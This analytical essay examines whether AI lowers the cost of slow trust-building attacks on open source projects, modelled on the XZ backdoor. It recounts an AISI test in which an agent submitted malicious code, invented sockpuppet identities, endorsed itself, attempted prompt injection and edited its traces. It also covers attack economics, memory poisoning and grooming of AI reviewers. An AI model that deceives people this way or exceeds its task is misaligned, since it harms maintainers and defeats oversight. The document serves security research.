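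| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in about a fifth of its runs, but that share is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. The runs also influenced each other. An agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others on the same task to work with it and reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts.

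The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent, using Mythos 5, searched the internet for terms related to its task. It found a public open source project, apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, and opened a pull request that presented harmful code as a crash fix.

The agent then researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and sent emails under invented names to get the change accepted. Some of its messages to people outside the test contained harmful code. It also tried prompt injection against other people's coding agents.

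A member of the public grew suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment meant for malware. The agent briefly had access to that environment, but AISI has found no resulting harm. The person then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware and that nobody should merge it.

The agent denied this. A second account, which it also controlled, claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and the first account thanked the second for "the independent verification". Willison reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from the technical report, which shows that the agent meant the two comments to look uncoordinated. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer still refused to merge the code.

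AISI's staff discovered this on 28 July, when their security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring designed to watch the agents' actions in real time, so the first people able to stop the attack were a volunteer and a passer-by. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

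The harmful code was in an open pull request from an unknown account, so anyone could examine it before a maintainer made a decision. Collin lacked this advantage because, by the time of the XZ attack, Tan could put code into a release archive without proposing it to anybody.

#### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had made the agents' behaviour easier in several ways. It deliberately gave them open internet access, so none of them had to break out of the test environment. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block help with attacks. Neither model is sold in the configuration AISI tested. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

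AISI also made a mistake in the task's wording, which in a number of runs led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the error is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

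Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had disabled the filters and left the internet open. That setup explains the harmful code better than the false endorsement, because a filter that looks for hacking might easily pass a short, polite comment saying that a patch looks fine. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison fits because AISI asked for a solution without ruling out deceit, and the agent tried to get one by deceiving people.

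AISI can't say when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. This makes little difference to the maintainer, who received the same pull request and false endorsement either way, but it matters for predicting what agents will do in ordinary work. An agent that thought the maintainers were characters in an exercise might behave better on a job it recognised as real. One that knew they were real and deceived them anyway would be dangerous in many other settings.

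Most of what is publicly known so far about the agents' behaviour comes from AISI, the organisation that was running them, so outside checks would help. When AISI published its account in early August, it planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but was still working out the scope. METR doesn't appear to have published a review since. AISI also said it was investigating the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI. GitHub helped remove what the agents had left behind and, according to AISI, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

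### How close these cases come to a slow trust-building attack

None of the three incidents meets all the conditions for a slow trust-building attack.

| Case | Time | Standing earned by real work | Rights given because of it | Harm intended beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Attack post 8 hours into a 59-hour session | None known | None | No sign of it |
| Fedora | 7 weeks, mostly the last 15 days | Very little, plus an older history that may have been stolen | None, as the account already had its bug-tracker rights | Unknown |
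| AISI's test | 34.5 hours | None | None | The code was harmful from the start, but the agent may have thought the target was part of the exercise |

The AISI case comes closest to the pressure that strangers put on Collin. By the dates in the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, 68 days passed between Kumar's first complaint and Collin's announcement that a change of maintainers was under way. In under a day and a half, the AISI agent invented a contributor with a plausible fix and an apparently independent supporter, and wrote private messages to the maintainers. Nobody had told it to do any of this. Sockpuppets are now weaker evidence that someone planned a campaign, because an agent can invent them while trying to finish an unrelated task.

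But the agent used this pressure much less skilfully. Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about real delays and supported somebody who had been helping Collin for months. The agent's second account vouched for a stranger someone had just accused of spreading malware. Like whoever emailed the OpenJS Foundation in 2024, the agent hadn't done useful work first.

The Fedora agent came closer on that point, because it persuaded reviewers that it was an eager newcomer and got code into a release. If its patches had been correct and it had kept to one project, Kolman's team would have had little reason to suspect it. All three agents drew attention by behaving badly in public, so these incidents are poor evidence about whether anyone is running a more patient agent.

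Patience also requires a lasting identity. An agent's session may end after a few hours or days, but its accounts remain, and the next session can use saved notes to continue. MJ Rathbun's personality file described the agent's saved files as its memory. In AISI's test, agents in later runs started using accounts left behind by an earlier run, though nobody had arranged the handover. AISI shut the runs down on the fourth day, so nobody knows how long the agents would have kept using those identities.

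## Whether AI makes such campaigns cheaper

A slow trust-building attack takes months of patches, reviews and polite emails before the attacker gets anything in return. The argument that AI makes such attacks cheaper, and therefore more common, combines five claims:

- Skilled labour is the main cost of a campaign.
- AI can do that work well enough for maintainers to accept it.
- AI can keep up a convincing relationship for weeks or longer.
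- One operator can run many campaigns at once.
- The campaigns stay undetected at that scale.

The evidence is fairly good for the claims about labour and code, thinner for long relationships, and weakest for staying undetected.

### The price of 121 weeks

Jia Tan released the first backdoored version of XZ Utils 121 weeks after sending a first patch. Nobody knows how many hours the work took, but ten a week, including reviews and emails, is a reasonable guess, since Colomar's count of 690 commits averages fewer than six a week. The table compares the cost of Tan's campaign with that of campaigns in which AI does most of the work, assuming a programmer's time costs $60 an hour. All the figures are illustrative.

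| Weekly effort | Cost per week | Cost over 121 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of a programmer's time | $600 | $72,600 |
| One hour of supervision and $20 of model use | $80 | $9,680 |
| One hour of supervision and $100 of model use | $160 | $19,360 |
| Five hours of supervision and $20 of model use | $320 | $38,720 |
| No supervision and $20 of model use | $20 | $2,420 |

With one hour of supervision and $20 of model use a week, the cost falls by about 87%. Most of the remaining cost is the supervisor's pay, so cheaper AI would save little more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and it cites other estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the task and the level of performance. But even free AI would leave $7,260 to pay. An agent that needed five hours of supervision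 a week would cost more than half as much as doing the work by hand.

Some supervision is probably still worth paying for. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to a November 2026 report listed in its *Our latest work*. An unsupervised agent can also discredit the identity it is building, as the one in Fedora did.

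Labour is also the main cost of romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks gaining a stranger's trust online, by befriending or courting them, and then talk them into a fraudulent investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) is based on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust.

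All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, but none described a compound that used AI for the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than model use. A programmer who can satisfy a maintainer costs far more than a coerced worker with a script, so AI should start saving attackers money on open source projects sooner than in the compounds.

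### Code that maintainers accept

Pull requests written by agents do almost as well as people's when a developer submits them. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access permissions. They separated openly labelled agents from "silent" ones, which left traces in the commits even though a developer's account usually opened the pull request.

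Maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests from silent agents, 78.9% of those from people and 76.3% of those from labelled agents. Silent agents had the highest rate because they worked in projects that merge most of the pull requests they receive. Within the same project, maintainers merged silent agents' pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than people's, and labelled agents' 10.4 points less often than people's.

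A four-point disadvantage would hardly hinder an attacker. Labelling work as an agent's also seems to matter. Maintainers merged 86.6% of pull requests containing work by GitHub's Copilot when a developer submitted them, and 70.3% when the agent opened them itself. However, developers may have discarded the worst code first, and many were probably working on their own team's projects, where a stranger would find it harder to get code merged. Barrak and colleagues could also recognise an undisclosed agent only by the traces it left, so they would count its work as human if an attacker removed those traces.

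Other comparisons are less favorable to agents. *Merged, Not Measured* found that third parties approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's in the same projects, though approved pull requests from both groups were merged at the same rate. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates from 45% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex, whose rate for documentation was 92%.

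An attacker can choose a better agent and easier tasks. Tan earned a maintainer's trust with a record that contained more documentation and translation than program code.

The pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop mostly came from people who took less care. Raskin and colleagues traced those in their sample to 1,074 accounts, most of which had opened only one. Contributors disclosed using AI in 14% of cases. Some maintainers gave no stronger reason for rejecting a pull request than that the code looked AI-generated. But the sample contains only work that maintainers labelled as slop, so it can't show how much AI-written code they accepted without noticing.

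### A week of building trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested how well an AI builds trust over time. They told 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would text with two people for a week, for at least fifteen minutes a day each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now old models. The agent kept summaries of earlier conversations and imitated the pace and small mistakes of human texting.

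Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation to friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers dropped out for reasons unrelated to the study, leaving 22.

The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, and the human partner persuaded 18% (about ten people and four, respectively). Volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages and gave it higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust and feeling connected. Its lead in perceived reliability was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), and a maintainer choosing a colleague probably cares more about reliability than warmth.

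The installation figures are weaker evidence than they look. The AI recommended a productivity app and the person recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one kind of app. With so few people, the difference would be significant under an exact test for paired results only if all four who installed the person's app also installed the AI's. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice.

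The experiment does show that an AI can pass for a person for a week when nobody has warned the people it talks to. Some volunteers expressed doubts, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly, so people with a reason to suspect an AI may be much better at spotting one. Asking a partner directly whether it is an AI is little help. In a separate test, three models instructed to keep up a human identity never admitted to being an AI in 300 attempts.

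Tan's campaign lasted 121 times as long as this week-long experiment. Over two years, an agent would have far more chances to contradict itself, and anyone can reread its earlier messages on a mailing list. But a contributor's emails are easier to write than a friend's messages, because they are mostly technical and nobody is surprised when a volunteer takes three days to answer. The maintainer also has little need to feel close to someone whose patches keep working. The experiment therefore makes a longer deception plausible, but it doesn't show that an AI could manage one alone.

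Real operators still combine AI with human work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia with both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI considered even this degree of automation unusual.

### Running several identities

Governments, or people who appear to work for them, already use AI to help run fake personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to small and midsize publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October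 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write to editors and draft internal reports.

This operation is the closest parallel to a long campaign against maintainers. For fifteen months, editors judged strangers' work and sometimes accepted it, as maintainers do. But people ran the operation, and it produced only about one article a month for each invented journalist. The Russian operators hired researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and wrote much of the published material. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

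NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns based on fake social media accounts. The Iranian operators generated comments in batches, and hardly anyone reacted to them. An attacker on open source would have a similar reason to prefer one trusted contributor to a hundred unknown accounts.

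OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a more automated example, in which accounts ran fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants on social media and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several sites. Photographs of invented people are now hard to check by eye, too. Epoch AI found that US adults recognise images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to chance.

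Some operators already use invented identities to get work that comes with access. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes people who used false personas to apply for remote IT jobs and then controlled the laptops that employers sent out. They also researched tools that could help them get around live-video identity checks. An employer, like a maintainer, gives such a person access because the work seems good, though the employer also pays for the work.

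AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* says attackers now publish useful open source packages and maintain them for weeks or months before abusing them. It adds that AI lets them produce convincing documentation, plausible project histories and invented maintainers, but it names no package built up this way. Such a campaign isn't a slow trust-building attack as defined earlier, because no existing maintainer grants the attacker any rights. But cheap AI labour may help attackers with these campaigns first, since they don't have to persuade a maintainer of anything.

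The reports support the claim that one operator can run several identities at once, but they don't show anyone running dozens of skilled contributors, each with its own long history on a different project.

### How exposure limits scale

Suppose an operator runs *N* campaigns and each has a 5% chance of exposure before it pays off. If exposing one lets investigators find all the others, the operator gets something only when nobody exposes any of them. The probability of that is 0.95 to the power *N*, so the expected number of surviving campaigns is

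*N* × 0.95^*N*.

Expected successes are proportional to this number, though not every survivor succeeds, because the operator still has to win access and deliver a working payload. Going from *N* campaigns to *N* + 1 multiplies it by 0.95 × (*N* + 1)/*N*. That factor is above 1 when *N* is below 19 and equal to 1 when *N* is 19, so nineteen and twenty campaigns give the same result. Each campaign after the twentieth lowers the expected number of successes, because the added risk to the others outweighs the new campaign's own chance of success.

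If nobody can link the campaigns, each survives or fails separately, and the expected number of survivors is 0.95 × *N*, which keeps growing.

| Campaigns | Chance that nobody exposes any | Expected survivors if one exposure reveals all | Expected survivors if nobody can link them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 70% | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.2 | 19 |
| 50 | 8% | 3.8 | 47.5 |
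| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 95 |

An operator with $72,600 could run one campaign by hand or seven with AI at $9,680 each. Even if exposing one of the seven would reveal them all, the expected number of surviving campaigns would be about five times as high with AI. An operator with $1.45 million could already run twenty campaigns by hand. AI would cut the cost of those twenty by more than $1.2 million, but a twenty-first would not be worthwhile at any price as long as all the campaigns can be linked.

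The best number of campaigns for an attacker is roughly one divided by each campaign's chance of exposure. That is about 100 if the chance is 1%, and only four or five if it is 20%. At 5%, the best number is 20, but it would rise to about 200 if each exposure had only a one in ten chance of revealing any other given campaign. About 70 of those 200 would be expected to survive. Making campaigns harder to link can therefore increase an attacker's successes as much as making them cheaper.

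Investigators do find links between attacks, but often late. While studying the axios attack of March 2026, Amazon's researchers found an internet domain registered in 2025 that led them to typo-crypto, an npm package the same North Korean group had compromised in March 2025. They also attribute the September 2025 attacks on the packages debug and chalk to the group, with medium confidence, based on reused code and similar methods. All of these attacks had taken place by the time the researchers linked them. Such late links help investigators understand an operator, but protect only projects it hasn't yet attacked.

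The Iranian case was similar. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), one of the seven invented names, "Michael Harrison", had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles under the seven names kept appearing until October, so exposing one identity evidently doesn't always stop the others quickly.

Using AI can make an attacker's campaigns easier or harder to link to one another. The seven journalists could have looked unrelated to the editors of a dozen publications, but OpenAI could connect them because the operators had used its service for all of them. Similarly, a company that supplies the AI may be able to see that one operator is behind newcomers to several projects, even though each maintainer sees only one of them. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the work across several companies' models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting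 malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some threat actors use different models for different parts of their work. Running a downloadable model on private computers would leave the AI companies with no record.

Automatic filters are unlikely to catch the trust-building work. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 generated conversations from the trust-building stage of a romance scam through three companies' moderation tools. No tool flagged more than 18.8% of them, and every flag was for an irrelevant reason, such as classifying a joke as harassment. A filter would have even less to detect in a genuine bug fix submitted to gain trust for a later attack.

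On the other hand, campaigns run by the same operator tend to share habits. An agent may structure its explanations the same way in every project, work at the same hours or repeat an unusual mistake. AWS expects AI to weaken detection based on repeated code, because attackers can rewrite each copy, but this doesn't disguise how a contributor behaves over two years.

The two columns of expected survivors are extremes. An operator who staggered the start dates might finish some campaigns before anyone exposed another. Conversely, a single exposure could hurt even campaigns that nobody can link to it, by making maintainers everywhere more suspicious of helpful newcomers. Nobody has measured the 5% either, and it is both the least certain number in the calculation and the one that most affects the result.

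### What a lower price doesn't change

AI can't make the two years pass faster, and waiting is risky. If the change to systemd that threatened the XZ backdoor in 2024 had come a year earlier, most of Tan's work would have been wasted. An operator running twenty campaigns can tolerate losing some this way, but still has to wait for the rest.

Good payloads are also scarce. Merged patches are useful to an attacker only if the project offers a route to something valuable and the attacker can build a backdoor that works on many different machines without anyone noticing. Tan's backdoor was noticed because it slowed down logins. If designing and testing a payload costs $50,000, and AI doesn't reduce that, the whole campaign costs $122,600 by hand and $59,680 with AI, so the saving falls from 87% to about half. An attacker running many campaigns would need a new payload for each, because reusing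 one would link them.

AI may also make payloads easier to produce. AWS reports that attackers can use it to surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of coherent, well-documented code. This makes the code more convincing, but the attacker still has to find a route to the target, like the one from a compression library into OpenSSH.

The richest attackers had little need for AI to make these campaigns cheaper. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI saw signs that Chinese law enforcement was putting a great deal of money and staff into silencing critics over a long period. A government that can pay for that could afford many campaigns at $72,600 each. If a state was behind XZ, as Schneier suspects, cost does not explain why such attacks were rare.

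However, a government may have more trouble finding people than money. Every programmer who poses as an invented contributor for two years knows about the operation and could reveal it. An agency that replaced most of them with AI would have fewer people who could expose it and less to organise. The reduced organising may be why the Russian operators seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR.

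Stealing a maintainer's access is still quicker than slowly building trust. The axios attackers gained access about two weeks after first contacting the maintainer. If five people had worked on the attack full time at $60 an hour, it would have cost $24,000. That is more than the $9,680 for an AI-assisted slow campaign, but the theft gave the attackers access more than two years sooner. AI can also make it cheaper to befriend a maintainer in order to steal access. Attackers can do a great deal of damage quickly with stolen access. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz Research that the debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

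Stolen access rarely lasts, though. The axios attackers lost theirs within hours, while Tan could have kept publishing releases indefinitely if nobody had found the backdoor. Criminals who want money quickly don't need lasting access, so most will keep stealing accounts even if slow campaigns become almost free. The slow attack suits someone who wants lasting, secret access, such as an intelligence service or a group that sells access to others.

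### Who gains most if costs fall

The attackers who would gain most are those who can build a payload and are willing to wait, but can't pay a programmer for two years. They might be small criminal groups, companies that sell hacking services, or the intelligence agencies of poorer countries. They could run seven campaigns for the price of one. Even if investigators could link all seven, that is well below the number at which adding another would lower the expected number of successes. Rich governments hardly need the savings, and would gain much more from keeping their campaigns unlinked. People with little technical skill would gain least, because AI might get their patches merged but they would have nothing valuable to do with the access.

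Lower costs would also make smaller projects worth attacking. With a 10% chance of success, a $72,600 campaign makes sense only if the prize is worth more than $726,000. If the campaign costs $9,680, the prize only has to be worth more than $96,800, leaving aside the cost of the payload. Many more projects offer a prize that large, and they are less likely than XZ Utils to have users like Andres Freund, who investigated a login that was half a second too slow.

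## Where an AI agent's trust in a contributor could build up

Jia Tan's campaign worked because Lasse Collin gradually came to trust a stranger. A language model doesn't change in this way. Its behaviour depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers its developer set during training. The weights stay the same between sessions, so the same model reviews a contributor's first patch and their five-hundredth. Grooming works by changing its target, so it isn't obvious that it would work on an AI reviewer.

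The text an AI agent reads can change from one session to the next, the agent's developer can retrain it, and its owner can give it more freedom. Trust in a contributor could build up through any of these changes.

### A reviewer without memory and a reviewer with a note

Suppose an AI reviewer keeps no memory and sees only the project's code and the proposed change. A contributor sends it a sound patch every day for two years, then sends one with a hidden flaw. The reviewer treats the contributor as a stranger each time, so the two years of sound patches don't make it any less likely to catch the flaw.

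But a reviewer without memory also forgets bad behaviour. It won't know that the same account sent something suspicious last week, so somebody else would have to notice the failed attempts. If each flawed patch had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose the AI reviewer keeps a note on each contributor and reads it before every review. After a few months, the note on this contributor is "reliable, reviewed lightly". Nobody tricked the agent into writing it, and "reliable" is true. The agent may have written "reviewed lightly" to record how it handled the last few patches, but in a later session it could easily read those words as an instruction for handling the next one.

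Such a note also tends to confirm itself, because lighter reviews find fewer flaws. Suppose one in ten of the contributor's patches has a flaw, and that a full review catches 90% of flaws while a light one catches 30%. The reviewer would find nine flaws per hundred patches with full reviews but only three with light ones, so the contributor's record would look better even though the patches had not improved.

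### How grooming differs from framing, injection and poisoning

The contributor in the second example is grooming the reviewer over a long series of patches. Three other techniques can also mislead an agent, but they work differently:

- **Framing** takes a single misleading description and needs no earlier contact.
- **Prompt injection** also takes a single message, but one that gives the agent a disguised order.
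- **Data poisoning** alters the examples from which a model learns, so it changes the weights themselves.

A defender can look for a description that doesn't match the code, instructions aimed at the agent, or planted training examples. But grooming may involve nothing false or improper until its last step.

Attackers can combine these techniques. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to save a false statement or a harmful instruction, usually by prompt injection, and the agent acts on it in a later session. Despite its name, memory poisoning doesn't involve training the model. *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026) uses "training" loosely to describe text that misleads an AI reviewer as it reads, without changing the model's weights.

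The table lists six places where an agent's trust in a contributor could build up.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Can small, honest-looking steps shift it? | How a maintainer can inspect or reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Until the session ends | Yes, within the session | Read the log, or start a new session |
| Persistent memory | The agent, influenced by what it reads | From weeks to indefinitely | Yes, if the agent records opinions of people | Read and delete entries, or turn memory off |
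| Instruction files | Anyone who can get a change merged, and sometimes anyone who proposes one | Until somebody edits them | Yes, through reasonable-looking exceptions | Read the file's history and undo changes |
| Public record | The contributor and everyone who deals with them | Indefinitely | Yes | Easy to read and impossible to reset, but the agent can be kept from seeing it |
| Later training | The developer, using data that contributors helped to create | Until the developer replaces the model | Possibly, but the effect is probably weak | Hard to inspect; return to an earlier model |
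| Human owner | The owner, influenced by the contributor and the agent | Until the owner reconsiders | Yes | Check the agent's permissions and restore stricter ones |

### The current conversation

A contributor can reply to an AI reviewer many times in one pull request, and each reply becomes part of the text the model reads before answering again. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested how much ten rounds of argument could change a model's answers. They asked models about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, had each model debate another that took the opposite side, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position.

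After the debates, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and the share rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by presenting information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions but changed its actions in 40.0% of cases. Stated positions mostly changed early in the conversation, while the models' actions kept changing as it went on. Asking an agent whether a contributor has changed its mind may therefore be a poor test of whether the agent will act differently.

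The questions were contested, and the researchers chose the safety ones because models had disagreed about them. A reviewer can check a claim about a patch against the code, so it should be harder to persuade. All the models are also more than a year old.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that are spread across the material an agent reads during a task. Its 644 cases, set in 28 simulated settings, cover five kinds of attack. In the kind most like grooming, an agent has a goal such as buying the cheapest suitable product, and over as many as 15 turns it reads pieces of text that each look harmless alone but favour a different goal. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in 5.3% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, 73.7% with GPT-5.1 and 92.2% with Qwen-3.

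Jiang and colleagues also compared a single injected instruction with one spread over several turns. Spreading it out raised the success rate against GPT-5.1 from about 2% to 21.5%, but barely changed it against Gemini 3 Flash and left it at zero against Claude. Gradual pressure works better on some models, so a test that uses only single messages can make a model look safer than it is. For this gradual attack on the agent's goal, repeating the user's request at every turn cut the success rate against GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 31.0%.

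A conversation affects an agent only until the session ends, unless the agent saves something from it or rereads the thread later. A contributor trying to build trust over months therefore gains little from conversation alone.

### Persistent memory

Memory is the most direct way for trust in a contributor to build up when the agent's model is fixed, because it can change the text the model starts each session with. It matters most whether the agent records facts about the code or opinions about people.

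GitHub's Copilot is designed to record facts about the code. GitHub's documentation gives a project's coding conventions and build commands as examples. Copilot stores each fact with references to the code that supports it, and checks those references before using the fact. It deletes anything that has gone unused for 28 days, although each successful use may restart that period. Copilot stores users' personal preferences separately, and its reviewer ignores them. The project's owners can read and delete the stored facts. They can also turn memory off for the whole repository, according to a May update from GitHub (2026).

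Copilot creates these facts only in response to actions by people with write access to the repository. Outsiders therefore can't start the process, but their text may still enter it. For example, when a maintainer with write access asks Copilot to review an outsider's patch, Copilot reads what the outsider wrote. Copilot can also learn from unmerged pull requests, though it should discard any fact that the current code doesn't support.

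*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a test of these checks. GitHub's engineers planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every case the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. This is good evidence that the design resists false facts about code, but it doesn't cover the note in the thought experiment, because no line of code can contradict the claim that a contributor is "reliable". If the note cited the contributor's merged patches, the agent would look them up and find that they were good.

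Other products store looser statements. CodeRabbit's documentation describes "learnings", plain-language review preferences that its AI reviewer loads before each comment. Depending on the settings, a learning can apply to one repository or to all of an organisation's repositories. A learning from an open pull request applies only to that pull request at first, which limits how quickly a newcomer can influence other reviews.

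Some experimental systems already keep explicit records of trust. In *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for simulating groups of agents, each agent has a stored trust level and history for every other agent it has met. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a simulated AI supervisor updates its trust in a worker based on its memory of their past dealings. Neither system maintains code, but both show that a developer could easily set up a code-maintaining agent to store notes like "reliable" about contributors.

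#### Whether agents with memory check less

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the two thought experiments. Four agents play a series of escape games that require a four-part password, and each agent knows only its own part. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if no agent submits a password, the game kills one of them at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model being tested. The fourth follows a script, so Chen can decide when it makes mistakes.

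Chen compared agents that carried a running summary from game to game with copies that had no memory of earlier games. When the scripted teammate was always right, the four larger models checked far less often with the summary than without it.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% |
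| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% |

Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a weaker effect or almost none. The agents also gave the record of earlier games as their reason, and one Opus agent wrote that those games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

The figures count checks on the whole team. By the shares Chen reports, less than a third of the reduction for any of the four models came from fewer checks on the scripted teammate. Most of it came from fewer checks on the other players, which were copies of the same model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good record makes agents check less in general than that it makes them trust a particular partner. This could be worse for a project, since the agent might also review other contributors less closely.

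Mistakes only partly reversed the effect. When the scripted teammate failed twice after three good games, Opus went back up to 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet to 2.87, both well below their levels without memory. Both Claude models also focused on the culprit more after two failures in a row than after two failures far apart. Chen suggests that the agents carry a compressed story about their partner, in which isolated failures are less likely to add up to a pattern. If a maintainer lets an agent summarise its own dealings with contributors, the summary will probably leave out some warning signs.

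Chen's puzzles were simple arithmetic, the games rewarded agents for saving coins, and each model had only five runs with a reliable teammate. Nobody knows whether the same models would relax as much when reviewing code.

Memory doesn't always increase trust. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that in repeated games, some models cooperated most when they could recall only about five rounds or fewer, and that a longer history seemed to slow the recovery of trust. Memory can also help an agent recognise a bad actor. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulation of running a business, agents must use repeated failures to identify clients who are trying to harm them. They see only the last 20 turns, so they can connect older failures only if they wrote them down.

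#### What happens after a false memory gets in

Most other experiments on agent memory study planted falsehoods. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants 700 combinations of an ordinary document and a false memory hidden in it. The falsehoods most relevant to a code reviewer are those meant to influence later actions. When the assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of these falsehoods and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

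The models differed much less once a false memory had been saved. In later tasks on a related subject, Sonnet acted on the memory in 60% of the tests where it had retrieved it, and the other five models did so in 79% to 89%. In unrelated tasks, the rate was between 6% and 17%. Sonnet's main protection was evidently that it saved the falsehood less often than the other models did. That might not help against grooming, because an agent has no obvious reason not to save a true statement that a contributor has done good work.

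Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text for longer in *MemoryDojo*. They put one harmful instruction into something an agent read in its first session, then gave the agent ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In tests limited to one kind of work, with up to 35 sessions each, the instruction changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. Refining the instruction's wording for each system raised the range to 30% to 71%.

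The instruction had less effect when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, changing at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one memory system. But an agent that acted on the instruction sometimes saved a record of doing so, and later sessions could then retrieve both the instruction and the record. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. The note "reviewed lightly" could gain influence in the same way, as each light review added another precedent.

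*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. Turning memory off would avoid the problem, but owners have a reason to leave it on. In GitHub's trials, people merged 90% of its coding agent's pull requests when the agent had memory and 83% when it didn't.

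#### What nobody has tested

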